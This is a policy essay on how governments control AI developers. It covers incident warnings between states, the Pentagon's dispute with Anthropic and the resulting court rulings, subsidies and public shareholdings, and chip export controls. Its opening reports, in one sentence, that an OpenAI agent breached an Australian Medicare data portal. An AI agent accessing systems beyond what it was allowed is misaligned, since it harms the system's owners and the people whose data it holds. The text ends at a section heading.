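When companies hold information about a security incident, governments may not learn of it for months. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

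Australia is an American ally, and the damage was small. A three-month delay after a similar breach of a Chinese military hospital could be much more dangerous, because Chinese investigators might find the intrusion and mistake it for an American attack. An incident channel would not help if the company had not told the US government.

State control does not ensure prompt warnings either. The Soviet government ran the Chernobyl nuclear plant but did not warn neighbouring countries when a reactor exploded in April 1986. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout two days later. Within months, governments adopted the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), which requires states to report accidents that could spread dangerous radiation across borders. It covers facilities run by the state and by companies under its jurisdiction.

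The AI channel could work the same way. The United States would commit to warning China, and because private companies control the technology, American law would have to require developers to tell the government within, say, 24 hours.

The other incident went better for two governments, those of the US and Britain. On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) says that they told the US government first. They named no algorithms, withheld their methods and described the weaknesses as no immediate threat to the public. The US government briefed Britain, whose cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption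 threat* (2026).

The warning went from the companies to their home government, then to a close ally. That order suits Washington but would not reassure a rival. Spies may be able to exploit a weakness in widely used cryptography until everyone has replaced the affected systems, so the US government would have a reason to delay any warning to Beijing. The September agreement does not clearly cover such a case, since discovering a weakness is not obviously an "incident".

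A state laboratory might have told the public nothing. *NSA officials worried about the day its potent hacking tool would get loose* (Nakashima and Timberg, 2017) reported that the US National Security Agency had exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years and warned Microsoft only after learning that someone had stolen the tool. OpenAI and Anthropic have customers to protect and reputations to lose, which probably made them more willing to announce that a problem existed. But they also chose whom to tell first, and the Seoul commitments would not have stopped them from choosing a large customer.

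## Why do governments keep changing how they control private developers?

Over the past thirty years, the US government has tried several ways of controlling the companies that develop military AI, and none has satisfied it for long. *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation* (Johansen and Kruck, 2025) argues that these changes will continue because a government cannot get the most from private experts and fully control them at the same time.

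Governments face what is called the competence–control trade-off. Strict rules slow experts down and may drive them away, but experts who are left alone may refuse to build what the government wants or may sell what they build to a rival. Whichever the government chooses, officials soon miss what they gave up and start another round of reforms.

### Four ways to control a company

Johansen and Kruck sort methods of control into four modes. These differ in whether the government gives orders or offers incentives, and in whether it builds up its own expertise or writes rules for people who already have some.

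Two pressures determine which mode a government picks. When technology changes quickly, companies know far more than officials do, so officials prefer light rules that leave the experts free. When rivalry with another power is strong, officials have less patience with independent companies and more money to spend on doing the work themselves. If both pressures are strong, the government still needs the companies but wants more control over them, so it keeps buying from them under strict rules.

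| Technological change | Rivalry | Predicted mode | What the government does | US phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Moderate | **Collaborative capacity-building** | Pools money and expertise with companies | 1990s |
| Strong | Moderate | **Soft regulation** | Encourages voluntary guidelines and enforces little | 2000s to mid-2010s |
| Moderate | Strong | **Centralised capacity-building** | Builds its own expertise so that it can do without companies | Mid to late 2010s |
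| Strong | Strong | **Hard regulation** | Relies on companies but binds them with rules and penalties | Early 2020s |

### Thirty years of autonomous weapons

Johansen and Kruck tested the theory on American work on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human involvement once switched on. They measured rivalry mainly by comparing American and Chinese military spending, and technological change by counting AI patents and the compute used in training. They also searched official documents for signs that these pressures had influenced decisions.

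In the 1990s, the United States spent about thirteen times as much on defence as China, and AI research was just recovering from a slump. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, led much of the work with universities and companies, with mixed results. DARPA ended its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1993 without achieving artificial general intelligence, and the military abandoned an early project to build autonomous loitering weapons.

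Progress then sped up. The number of AI patents granted or filed worldwide each year almost tripled between 2000 and 2010, while American officials still saw China mainly as an economic competitor. They let companies lead, and DARPA held prize contests for driverless vehicles. Letting companies lead weakened the government's control. In Future Combat Systems, a plan for networked crewed and robotic vehicles, the Army treated its main contractor, Boeing, almost as a partner, had trouble overseeing it, and eventually cancelled the programme.

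In 2010, the United States outspent China by a factor of about seven, but by 2015 that had fallen to 3.7. China later announced that it intended to lead the world in AI by 2030. AI patents levelled off and dipped around 2016. The Pentagon put more money into its own research agencies and in 2018 created the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center to coordinate its AI work, but it struggled to compete with companies for staff. The Navy changed its requirements for a semi-autonomous combat drone so often that it ended up with a refuelling aircraft.

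In the early 2020s, rivalry remained strong and technological change sped up again, with AI patents rising 62.7 per cent from 2021 to 2022. The Pentagon bought much more from companies but also imposed more rules, including a list of approved drones and stricter testing. Congress barred government agencies from buying Chinese drones, and the government restricted chip exports to China over the objections of American producers.

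Party politics does not explain these changes well. Soft regulation began under George W. Bush and continued in Barack Obama's first term. Centralised capacity-building began in Obama's second term and peaked under Donald Trump, although Republicans usually prefer markets to state programmes.

### How good is the evidence?

The study covers one country and one field, and each combination of pressures occurs only once. If the four modes had come in random order, all four would have matched the predictions one time in 24. Johansen and Kruck knew which mode came when as they judged whether each pressure was "moderate" or "strong", so the match is less impressive than those odds would otherwise make it.

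Their most doubtful judgement is that technological change was moderate in the mid to late 2010s. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, and Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017.

Johansen and Kruck's compute figures are also a problem. They say training compute was still doubling every 18 to 24 months in the late 2010s and began doubling every 3.4 months only in the early 2020s. But OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (Amodei and Hernandez, 2018) had already reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had been doubling every 3.4 months since 2012. At that rate, compute grows more than elevenfold in a year, compared with about one and a half times at the old pace. If compute was already growing that fast, the theory predicts hard regulation for the late 2010s and gets one of its four phases wrong.

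The spending ratio raises a similar question. It nearly halved twice, from 13 to 7 and then from 7 to 3.7, but Johansen and Kruck call rivalry moderate after the first fall and strong after the second. This is defensible because the second fall was much quicker and officials were more worried by then, but someone else could have put the line between moderate and strong at a different point.

The phases also overlap. The Pentagon issued its directive on autonomous weapons in November 2012, during the soft regulation years, but Johansen and Kruck use it as evidence of centralised capacity-building. They count Google's AI principles as soft regulation, although Google published them in 2018, the year the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center opened.

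The trade-off is more convincing than the claim that two pressures determine how a government responds to it. The documents show officials worrying about both sides of the trade-off. The National Security Commission on AI, for instance, wanted the government to work more closely with companies but also to avoid relying too much on companies it did not control.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

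The Pentagon's clash with Anthropic became public after the study came out, which makes it a fairer test of the study's theory. Both pressures were still strong in early 2026, so the theory predicts binding rules backed by penalties.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. Most of the undisputed facts about what went wrong appear in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which quotes both sides' emails. Anthropic let the Pentagon use Claude for work such as analysing foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but its terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon accepted these terms for two years, during which it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million.

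In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for the former, and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI could do with data about Americans. In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

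The two sides disagree about how much say Anthropic wanted. Under Secretary Emil Michael declared that Anthropic's leaders said at a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports identified this as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

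On 24 February, Hegseth told Amodei that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable" but gave him three days to accept the new term. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would either declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The Pentagon would trade Anthropic's competence for control in the first case and try to get both in the second.

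Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. In the March ruling that first blocked these measures, republished as *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, Judge Rita Lin observed that under Hegseth's ban, a company using Claude to run a customer service chatbot could not have remained a defence contractor.

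Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March, but officials evidently still wanted the company's competence. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April, the government was discussing how to work with Anthropic on its new Mythos model.

### Two laws, two rulings

The Pentagon used two different laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts.

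| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| **Law** | A military procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| **Risk it covers** | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| **Ruling** | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September |

In California, Judge Lin ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing the company for criticising it. The Pentagon had claimed that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation, but later conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. Lin also noted that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

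The appeals court in Washington took a broader view of the risk. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that Anthropic had no remote "kill switch", but reasoned that the company shapes each new version of Claude through training and that the Pentagon could not keep using an old version forever. Under the 2018 law, it did not matter whether Anthropic's motives were good. Unlike Lin, he thought the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its public statements.

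Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to Bot Mutiny, she thought Congress had meant the law to cover deceptive acts such as sabotage, not a contractor openly enforcing its terms. She also warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words described the threats it had in mind.

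The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably grant the request, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). In August, Axios expected the government to appeal the California ruling (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

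The dispute broadly fits Johansen and Kruck's prediction. The Pentagon demanded a binding term and imposed a severe penalty when it did not get it. But their theory is mostly about companies that do poor work or let technology reach the wrong hands, whereas Anthropic was openly limiting what the government could do. They also say little about courts, which have so far decided how much of the penalty the government could impose. And the same administration was praising voluntary cooperation with AI companies in September, so it is hard to identify one prevailing mode of control.

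### Who should decide how the military uses AI?

The best argument for the Pentagon is democratic, since voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither can replace Anthropic's management. If every supplier set its own limits, the armed forces would work under different rules for each supplier, none approved by a legislature. Military planners also need to know in advance what their tools will do. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that the California court gave too little weight to the uncertainty planners face when a supplier of critical AI "reserves control over lawful military uses".

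One argument for Anthropic is that a developer knows its model's weaknesses better than its customers do. "Lawful" is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because the executive interprets much of the relevant law itself, sometimes in secret. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but the Pentagon wrote that rule and can rewrite it. And a company that declines to sell something has not taken over a military decision if the military can buy it elsewhere, and Hegseth said he had many other suppliers.

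Anthropic cited the unpredictability of AI as a reason to keep Claude out of autonomous warfare. At the appeal hearing, the judges who later ruled for the Pentagon treated the same unpredictability as a reason to distrust Anthropic, and Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That reason would apply equally to a supplier that accepted all of the Pentagon's terms.

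The two principles conflict less than the public dispute suggested. The Pentagon may insist on its terms, and a company may refuse them. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Neither principle justifies making a contractor stop using Claude for unrelated work. The Justice Department later told the California court that the designation did not require this, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

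Anthropic's position would be weakest if Michael was right about the phone calls. The military can plan around a fixed limit, but a company that grants exceptions during an emergency is taking part in operational decisions. The case for letting a supplier refuse would also be weaker if no other company could do the job, because its refusal would then be much like a veto.

### Google and Project Maven

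The Pentagon had reacted much more mildly when Google withdrew from Project Maven, a programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. Thousands of Google employees signed a letter against the work, as Shane and Wakabayashi (2018) reported in *‘The Business of War’*. In June 2018, Google said it would not renew the contract. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, then promised in *AI at Google: our principles* (2018) that the company would not design AI for weapons.

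The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors and did not blacklist Google. It founded the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center later that month. The timing fits Johansen and Kruck's idea that governments disappointed with one mode of control try another, although the Pentagon had already been planning to centralise its AI work.

One difference is that Google left, whereas Anthropic wanted to stay and keep its limits. Another is that, by 2026, contractors had built Claude into products they supplied to the government, so a dispute with one developer affected many other companies. The officials in charge had also changed, and two cases are too few to tell which difference mattered most.

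In 2025, Google dropped its pledge not to design AI for weapons. A rival government that had counted on Google's principles to restrain the American military would have been disappointed twice, first when other contractors took over the work and again when Google changed its policy.

### Can other states trust a promise about military AI?

Supplier contracts do not prevent a government from promising restraint, because it can do less than its contracts allow. Anthropic's terms, for example, would not stop the United States from promising never to use fully autonomous weapons. But a supplier's terms could obstruct a promise to act, such as a promise to defend an ally with a system whose supplier objected to that use.

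A supplier's limits might make a promise of restraint more believable if every capable supplier had them. Suppose three companies could each provide what the Pentagon wanted, and each had an 80 per cent chance of refusing a forbidden use (an invented figure). If they decided independently, the chance that at least one would agree is 1 − 0.8<sup>3</sup>, or about 49 per cent. With six companies, it rises to about 74 per cent. The penalty on Anthropic probably also makes refusal less likely, which was Henderson's worry.

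A rival such as China also could not check whether the Pentagon complies with such terms, since even the company that wrote them cannot. The California court found that Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts and has no technical means of enforcing its usage policy.

The dispute also affects how a rival might read American intentions. The Pentagon fought hard for the right to use Claude in any lawful way, including for lethal autonomous warfare. A cautious Chinese official would probably assume that the United States wants to keep that option, although the Pentagon's position doesn't prove that it plans to use Claude this way, since a military may object to any supplier's veto on principle. The understanding that Trump and Xi reached in November about human involvement in major military actions would do little to change that assumption, because it isn't law, and a contract that allows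 "any lawful use" would still allow the Pentagon to violate the understanding.

If Congress turned such a promise into a statute, the prohibited use would no longer be lawful, so every "any lawful use" contract would exclude it, whichever company held the contract. The limit would also remain when the government next changed its method of control, as it has done three times since the 1990s by Johansen and Kruck's count. A rival would still have to trust American courts and officials to enforce the statute, often in secret programmes.

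One advantage of private control was that outsiders could learn about the dispute. Because Anthropic could sue, court records now show which limits the American military accepted, which it rejected and how it treated a supplier that refused to back down. If scientists at a state laboratory had raised the same objections, their superiors could have overruled them in private, and other governments might never have heard about it.

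## What leverage do subsidies, infrastructure and public shareholdings give?

The Pentagon tried to change Anthropic's behaviour by cutting off its business. Governments can also offer companies something they need and attach conditions. This is part of industrial policy, the use of subsidies, loans, infrastructure, procurement or share purchases to shape an industry. Industrial policy gives a government leverage only while the company needs something the government can withhold.

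| Tool | What the company needs | What the state can withhold | How long the leverage lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Grants** | Money to build | Later instalments, and sometimes money already paid | Until the last repayment deadline |
| **Land and power** | A site, permits and a grid connection | Approval | Mostly until construction starts |
| **Public compute** | Chips it can't afford | Time on the machines | Until the company finds another supplier |
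| **Guaranteed purchases** | Predictable revenue | The next contract | Weak until the current contract runs out |
| **Shares with votes** | Capital | Its votes | While the state owns the shares |
| **Shares without votes** | Capital | Further investment | Very little after the purchase |

### The CHIPS Act

The CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $39 billion to bring chip factories to the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026) puts the country's share of world chipmaking capacity at about 10 per cent in 2022, down from 37 per cent in 1990.

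The Commerce Department pays in instalments, and a company that misses a milestone's due date loses the instalment tied to it. Each project also has a "clawback date", after which the department can demand its money back if the project is unfinished. According to GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, the department had paid out $13.1 billion by April 2026, about 42 per cent of the direct funding, so it could still withhold more than half.

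Some subsidy conditions cover more than construction. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Final National Security Guardrails for CHIPS for America* describes a ten-year bar on expanding significant chipmaking capacity in "foreign countries of concern", along with limits on joint research. These conditions also apply to foreign recipients, including Taiwan's TSMC, South Korea's Samsung and Germany's Bosch, so Washington can restrict what they build in China without asking their own governments to pass a law.

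The leverage a grant gives a government depends on what the company would lose by refusing it. Samsung's award of about $4.7 billion was 12.8 per cent of its planned investment in Texas. TSMC's award was $6.6 billion, but TSMC has since raised its planned investment so much that the award covers less than 4 per cent of it. If a new condition cost each company 5 per cent of its investment, Samsung would be better off accepting the condition to keep its award, while TSMC would be better off giving its award up.

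Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the Senate that 4 per cent or less of a company's investment was a "more appropriate" share for subsidies to cover. Smaller subsidies are a better deal for taxpayers, but they leave the government with less money it can threaten to withhold. According to the technology site Wccftech, TSMC said it would give up its award if the government tried to turn it into shares, and Lutnick indicated that the government would not seek shares in TSMC.

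For subsidies to give leverage, companies also have to believe that the government will pay. TSMC cited uncertainty over its award as one reason for delaying its second Arizona factory. The Commerce Department has since cancelled awards worth $7.8 billion of the $11 billion that Congress provided for chip research. The money for chip manufacturing was available only until the end of fiscal year 2026, so new awards depend on Congress providing more.

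None of these conditions affects which models developers train or release. A future grant could require chips to include the monitoring features that an international agreement might need, but Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, has no CHIPS Act manufacturing award.

### What the government got from Intel

In August 2025, the US government gave up some of its leverage over Intel in exchange for shares. Intel had won about $7.9 billion for factories and another $3.2 billion under Secure Enclave, a programme to supply chips for national security. Under the agreement described in Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), the government would release the remaining $5.7 billion of the factory money early and pay the Secure Enclave money on that programme's existing terms. In return for this $8.9 billion, Intel agreed to issue up to 433.3 million shares, or 9.9 per cent of the company, at an average of $20.47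 each.

The Intel shares gave the government little control. It has no seat on the board and no right to inside information. It must vote as the board recommends, except on a few matters, such as proposals that would damage its relationship with Intel.

A second *Form 8-K* (2025), signed four days later, shows that the government gave up the construction milestones, a share of the cash from very profitable projects, and workforce rules beyond those the law requires. The government kept the limits on expansion and research with certain foreign countries, and may still reclaim money if Intel breaks them. But GAO found that Intel's projects now count as complete once the company has spent $7.865 billion on eligible costs. Intel had already certified that it had spent at least that much, so by this definition the projects were complete when the deal closed, even if the factories were unfinished.

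The strongest lever in the deal is a warrant, a right to buy shares later at a fixed price. If Intel's stake in its chip manufacturing business falls below 51 per cent before late August 2030, the government can buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes*, valued the government's existing stake at $42 billion, which implies a share price of about $97. At that price, the warrant would let the government buy $23.3 billion of shares for $4.8 billion. Intel's other shareholders would bear most of the $18.5 billion difference, so the warrant gives them a good reason to keep the factories, but it does not deter any other decision.

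The government may also have gained some informal influence. OPB's *Intel agrees to give US government $8.9B stake in its company* (2025) reported that some analysts wondered whether companies would order more Intel chips to please President Trump. Any such influence would depend more on the president than on the shares.

By November 2026, the US government had stakes in 40 companies. Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State*, calls them "bids for control, without an exit strategy". The Intel terms fit "without an exit strategy" better than "bids for control". The LPE Project's *Intel and the New State Capitalism* goes further and calls the deal "corporate capture" that weakens the state's ability to direct development. This criticism is fair about the milestones, but it overlooks the limits on foreign expansion that remain in place.

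In some cases, the government used leverage it already had to get shares. Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* recounts that the government took a share with special rights, called a "golden share", in U.S. Steel as a condition of letting a Japanese company buy the steelmaker. The Cato Institute's *The Government’s Intel Bet Was Even Worse Than Expected* finds that other deals also appear to have depended on a permit, a subsidy or some other privilege. A golden share can preserve such leverage after the government has approved the sale, much more effectively than ordinary shares whose owner must vote with the board.

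The government's shareholdings may also be hard to manage or keep. Roytburg found no single list of them. They are spread over at least four agencies, and only the Development Finance Corporation has clear legal authority to own shares. Intel warned that courts, Congress or a later administration could void its deal. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that market strategists saw a growing risk of scrutiny as the midterm elections approached, and Democrats then won both houses of Congress. They may prefer to change the terms of public ownership rather than end it, since the idea also has supporters on the left. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, argue that critics overlook the civic benefits of public ownership.

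### Land, power and public computing

Permits may give a government more leverage than grants, and they cost it much less. To use hypothetical figures, suppose a developer has bought $10 billion of chips that lose a fifth of their value each year. Waiting six months for a site or a grid connection would cost it about $1 billion, so it might accept fairly demanding conditions to avoid the delay. CNAS recommends using approvals for AI infrastructure to impose basic safety and security conditions.

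In January 2025, President Biden ordered agencies to offer federal land for AI data centres. In return, developers would have had to match their electricity use with clean power and evaluate the national security implications of models developed there. President Trump revoked the order six months later.

Developers can also look for a more welcoming government. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, reported in 2025 that OpenAI had threatened to relocate if the US government did not support it enough. Moving a company abroad would be difficult, but a developer can easily choose a different American state for its next data centre.

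Public compute gives governments leverage mainly over developers that cannot afford their own. The European Commission is adapting its network of supercomputers for AI and has announced InvestAI, a €20 billion initiative to build "gigafactories" with about 100,000 AI chips each. In 2024, Canada's government committed up to C$2 billion to domestic AI computing, and India's government approved just over 100 billion rupees for a national programme that includes subsidised computing for researchers and start-ups.

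A start-up that depends on one of these machines would probably accept safety tests as a condition of using it. Anthropic has hundreds of billions of dollars in compute commitments, so it does not need these machines. The whole InvestAI budget is less than a thirtieth of what the five largest American spenders plan to invest in 2026 alone. The around €110 billion that France announced in February 2025 consisted of investment pledges, mostly from private and foreign investors, so the French state controls much less than that.

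Government purchases have a similar limit. CNAS wants governments to use their buying power to reward safe and secure AI, and this could work for products made mainly for governments. But the threat of losing the Pentagon's business did not make Anthropic concede. A long purchase guarantee would have bound the Pentagon too, because a government can't easily threaten to withhold an order it has promised to place.

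### Sharing the profits or overseeing the company?

In *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*, Wu (2026) asks which forms of public ownership would redistribute AI's gains and which would strengthen public oversight. The main American proposals differ considerably on this.

OpenAI's offer of a stake to the US government would mostly share profits. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* describes a donation of 1 to 5 per cent of the company to start a Public Wealth Fund that would pay returns to citizens. Even if a 5 per cent stake carried full voting rights, other shareholders could outvote it by 19 to 1.

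Senator Bernie Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would give the government a 50 per cent stake in every "systemically important" company in the AI industry, from developers to chipmakers. The stakes are meant to fund annual payments to every American, but they could also give the government oversight of the companies. If the shares carried ordinary votes, the government could block any shareholder decision that needed a majority.

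A government's voting power also depends on which class of shares it receives, because founders often hold shares with extra votes. Suppose founders own 10 shares with ten votes each, and everyone else owns 90 shares with one vote each. A government that received 10 of the ordinary shares would own a tenth of the company but have only about 5 per cent of the votes. If it received one founder share and nine ordinary ones, it would have 10 per cent of the votes. TaxProf Blog's *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?* (2026) proposes the second method, in which companies would give the government shares of each class in exact proportion to their existing mix.

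Others think the government should not use its shares to influence companies. Tech Policy Press' *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* proposes putting the shares in a separate fund, away from the ministries that regulate or buy AI, and capping or suspending their voting rights. This would reduce the risk of officials favouring companies in which the state holds shares or interfering with models' outputs. Oversight would then have to come from regulation.

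Public ownership could make an international agreement more expensive for the government. If the public owned half of a group of developers worth $2 trillion, and an agreement to slow down cut their value by a fifth (both figures are invented), the public would lose $200 billion, or nearly $600 for each American. Voters who received annual payments might join the companies in opposing the agreement.

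However, government stakes in every developer could weaken the race for a commercial prize that makes labs hurry in Gan's model. A government with equal stakes in all the labs would not care which one won, so if it had enough votes, it could push them all to slow down. A stake in OpenAI alone would strengthen that race, since the government would profit when OpenAI beat its rivals. Under either arrangement, the government would still want to stay ahead of China.

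### Who depends on whom?

The AI Now Institute argues that government support can make the state depend on the companies it backs. Once officials treat a few firms as essential to beating China, those firms become "too strategically important" to fail and can present any regulation as a threat to the country. The institute notes that industry has cited competition with China to oppose data protection and antitrust bills.

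Shareholding could add to this dependence. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) points to Norway, whose national wealth fund owns large stakes in oil companies. It says that the stakes have not made the companies greener and that Norway's dependence on them has held back its climate policy. Zuckerman's *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (2026) suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want the state as a shareholder as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own trouble making a profit.

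The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is some evidence against a strong version of this objection, because the government punished a developer whose models it still wanted. But the government had other suppliers, and punishing Anthropic would have been harder if no other company could do the work. Dependence therefore seems to come more from a lack of alternatives than from subsidies or shares themselves.

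The R Street Institute's *The Siren Song of the Golden Share* makes a different objection, that government ownership of transformative technology companies "reliably produces stagnation, cronyism, and competitive decline". TSMC is a counterexample. Taiwan's government provided nearly half of its founding capital in 1987, and the company now makes most of the world's advanced chips.

TSMC needed that capital because it was a new company with few other backers. Today's leading AI developers are in a much stronger position. The American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds* notes that stakes in AI companies would be the federal government's first in an industry's most dominant firms. If the government invested as much in Anthropic as it did in Intel, it would add only about 6 per cent to what Anthropic has already raised. Private investors can supply such sums without asking for safety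 conditions, so a government would probably need to use its powers over permits, exports or releases to gain much control.

### National champions and allies

Domestic AI programmes can also hinder cooperation between allies. In 2025, the US Congress raised the tax credit for building chip factories from 25 to 35 per cent, adding $2 billion to the subsidy for a $20 billion factory. If an ally matches the increase, the company may build where it would have built anyway, and whichever country gets the factory pays $2 billion more. The company also gains bargaining power over both governments.

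Public ownership may make allies less willing to rely on each other's companies. Intel, which made 76 per cent of its 2024 revenue outside the United States, warned that having the US government as a major shareholder could expose it to foreign subsidy laws and other restrictions. A developer with access to a foreign ministry's documents would presumably face more suspicion.

In *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, a Chatham House paper, Bego (2026) expects fear of dependence to push more countries towards "sovereign AI", which they control themselves. She thinks this could eventually produce rival blocs with incompatible technology, though she stresses that this forecast is speculative. If more countries had advanced models, more governments would also have to join an agreement for it to be effective. But a government with its own models and experts would be less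 exposed to a foreign supplier cutting it off, and better able to judge an agreement before signing it.

Pooling money would let European countries build larger data centres than most could afford alone, but they still compete over where to put them. Germany's governing parties, for instance, have agreed that the country should host at least one of the EU's gigafactories. Governments could also use shared public data centres to test arms control inspection methods with foreign experts, without first persuading a company to risk its trade secrets.

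## What leverage do chip export controls give?

A developer needs chips to train a frontier model, even if it can raise enough money privately to do without government subsidies. American companies design the best chips, so the US government can withhold them from Chinese developers, who badly want them. It has done so since October 2022, though it has changed its policy often.

### Why chips?

A few companies dominate each stage of making advanced AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them and TSMC manufactures them. TSMC needs lithography machines, which use light to print circuits onto silicon, and ASML of the Netherlands is the only company that makes the most advanced kind. The chips also need fast memory, most of which comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea. A government that can stop one of these companies from selling to China can hold up the finished chips.

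Officials can count chips, whereas someone can email a new training method abroad. But a chip's location does not determine who uses it, since a customer in Beijing can rent remote access to one in Malaysia.

The United States restricts exports of chipmaking equipment as well as chips. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) explains that SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's chips, cannot pack transistors as densely as TSMC because it cannot buy the best lithography machines. Somala and Bye expect Chinese replacements for these machines only after 2030. Chip controls slow Chinese developers now, and the equipment controls make it harder for China to replace foreign chips with its own.

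### How does an American rule reach a data centre in Malaysia?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, sets performance limits for chips. Anyone who wants to send a chip above those limits from the United States to China needs a licence. So does a dealer in Singapore who wants to resell American chips above the limits to China.

Most of these chips come from factories in Taiwan, so BIS also uses the foreign direct product rule. The rule makes a foreign-made product subject to American law if certain American technology or equipment was used to make it, which is true of nearly every advanced chip. A foreign company that ignores the rule risks penalties and losing its own American supplies.

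Until November 2026, these controls had a large gap because Chinese companies could rent chips abroad. Hess (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* that Moonshot was looking for Nvidia chips at European cloud companies because American law did not stop such companies from selling computing power to Chinese customers. The chips would have stayed in Europe, so nobody would have exported anything to China.

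A new rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 regulates how chips are used, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule also applies if a data centre already has its chips and later takes on such customers. Operators cannot avoid it by building the chips into foreign-made servers or splitting the work between linked sites. Operators that already had Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

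"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is roughly its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,980 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it about 15,800 units, so the limit is about 760 H100s. At 40 per cent of full speed, they would need more than five years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The rule therefore applies to customers far too small to train a frontier model.

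### Nvidia and four years of changing rules

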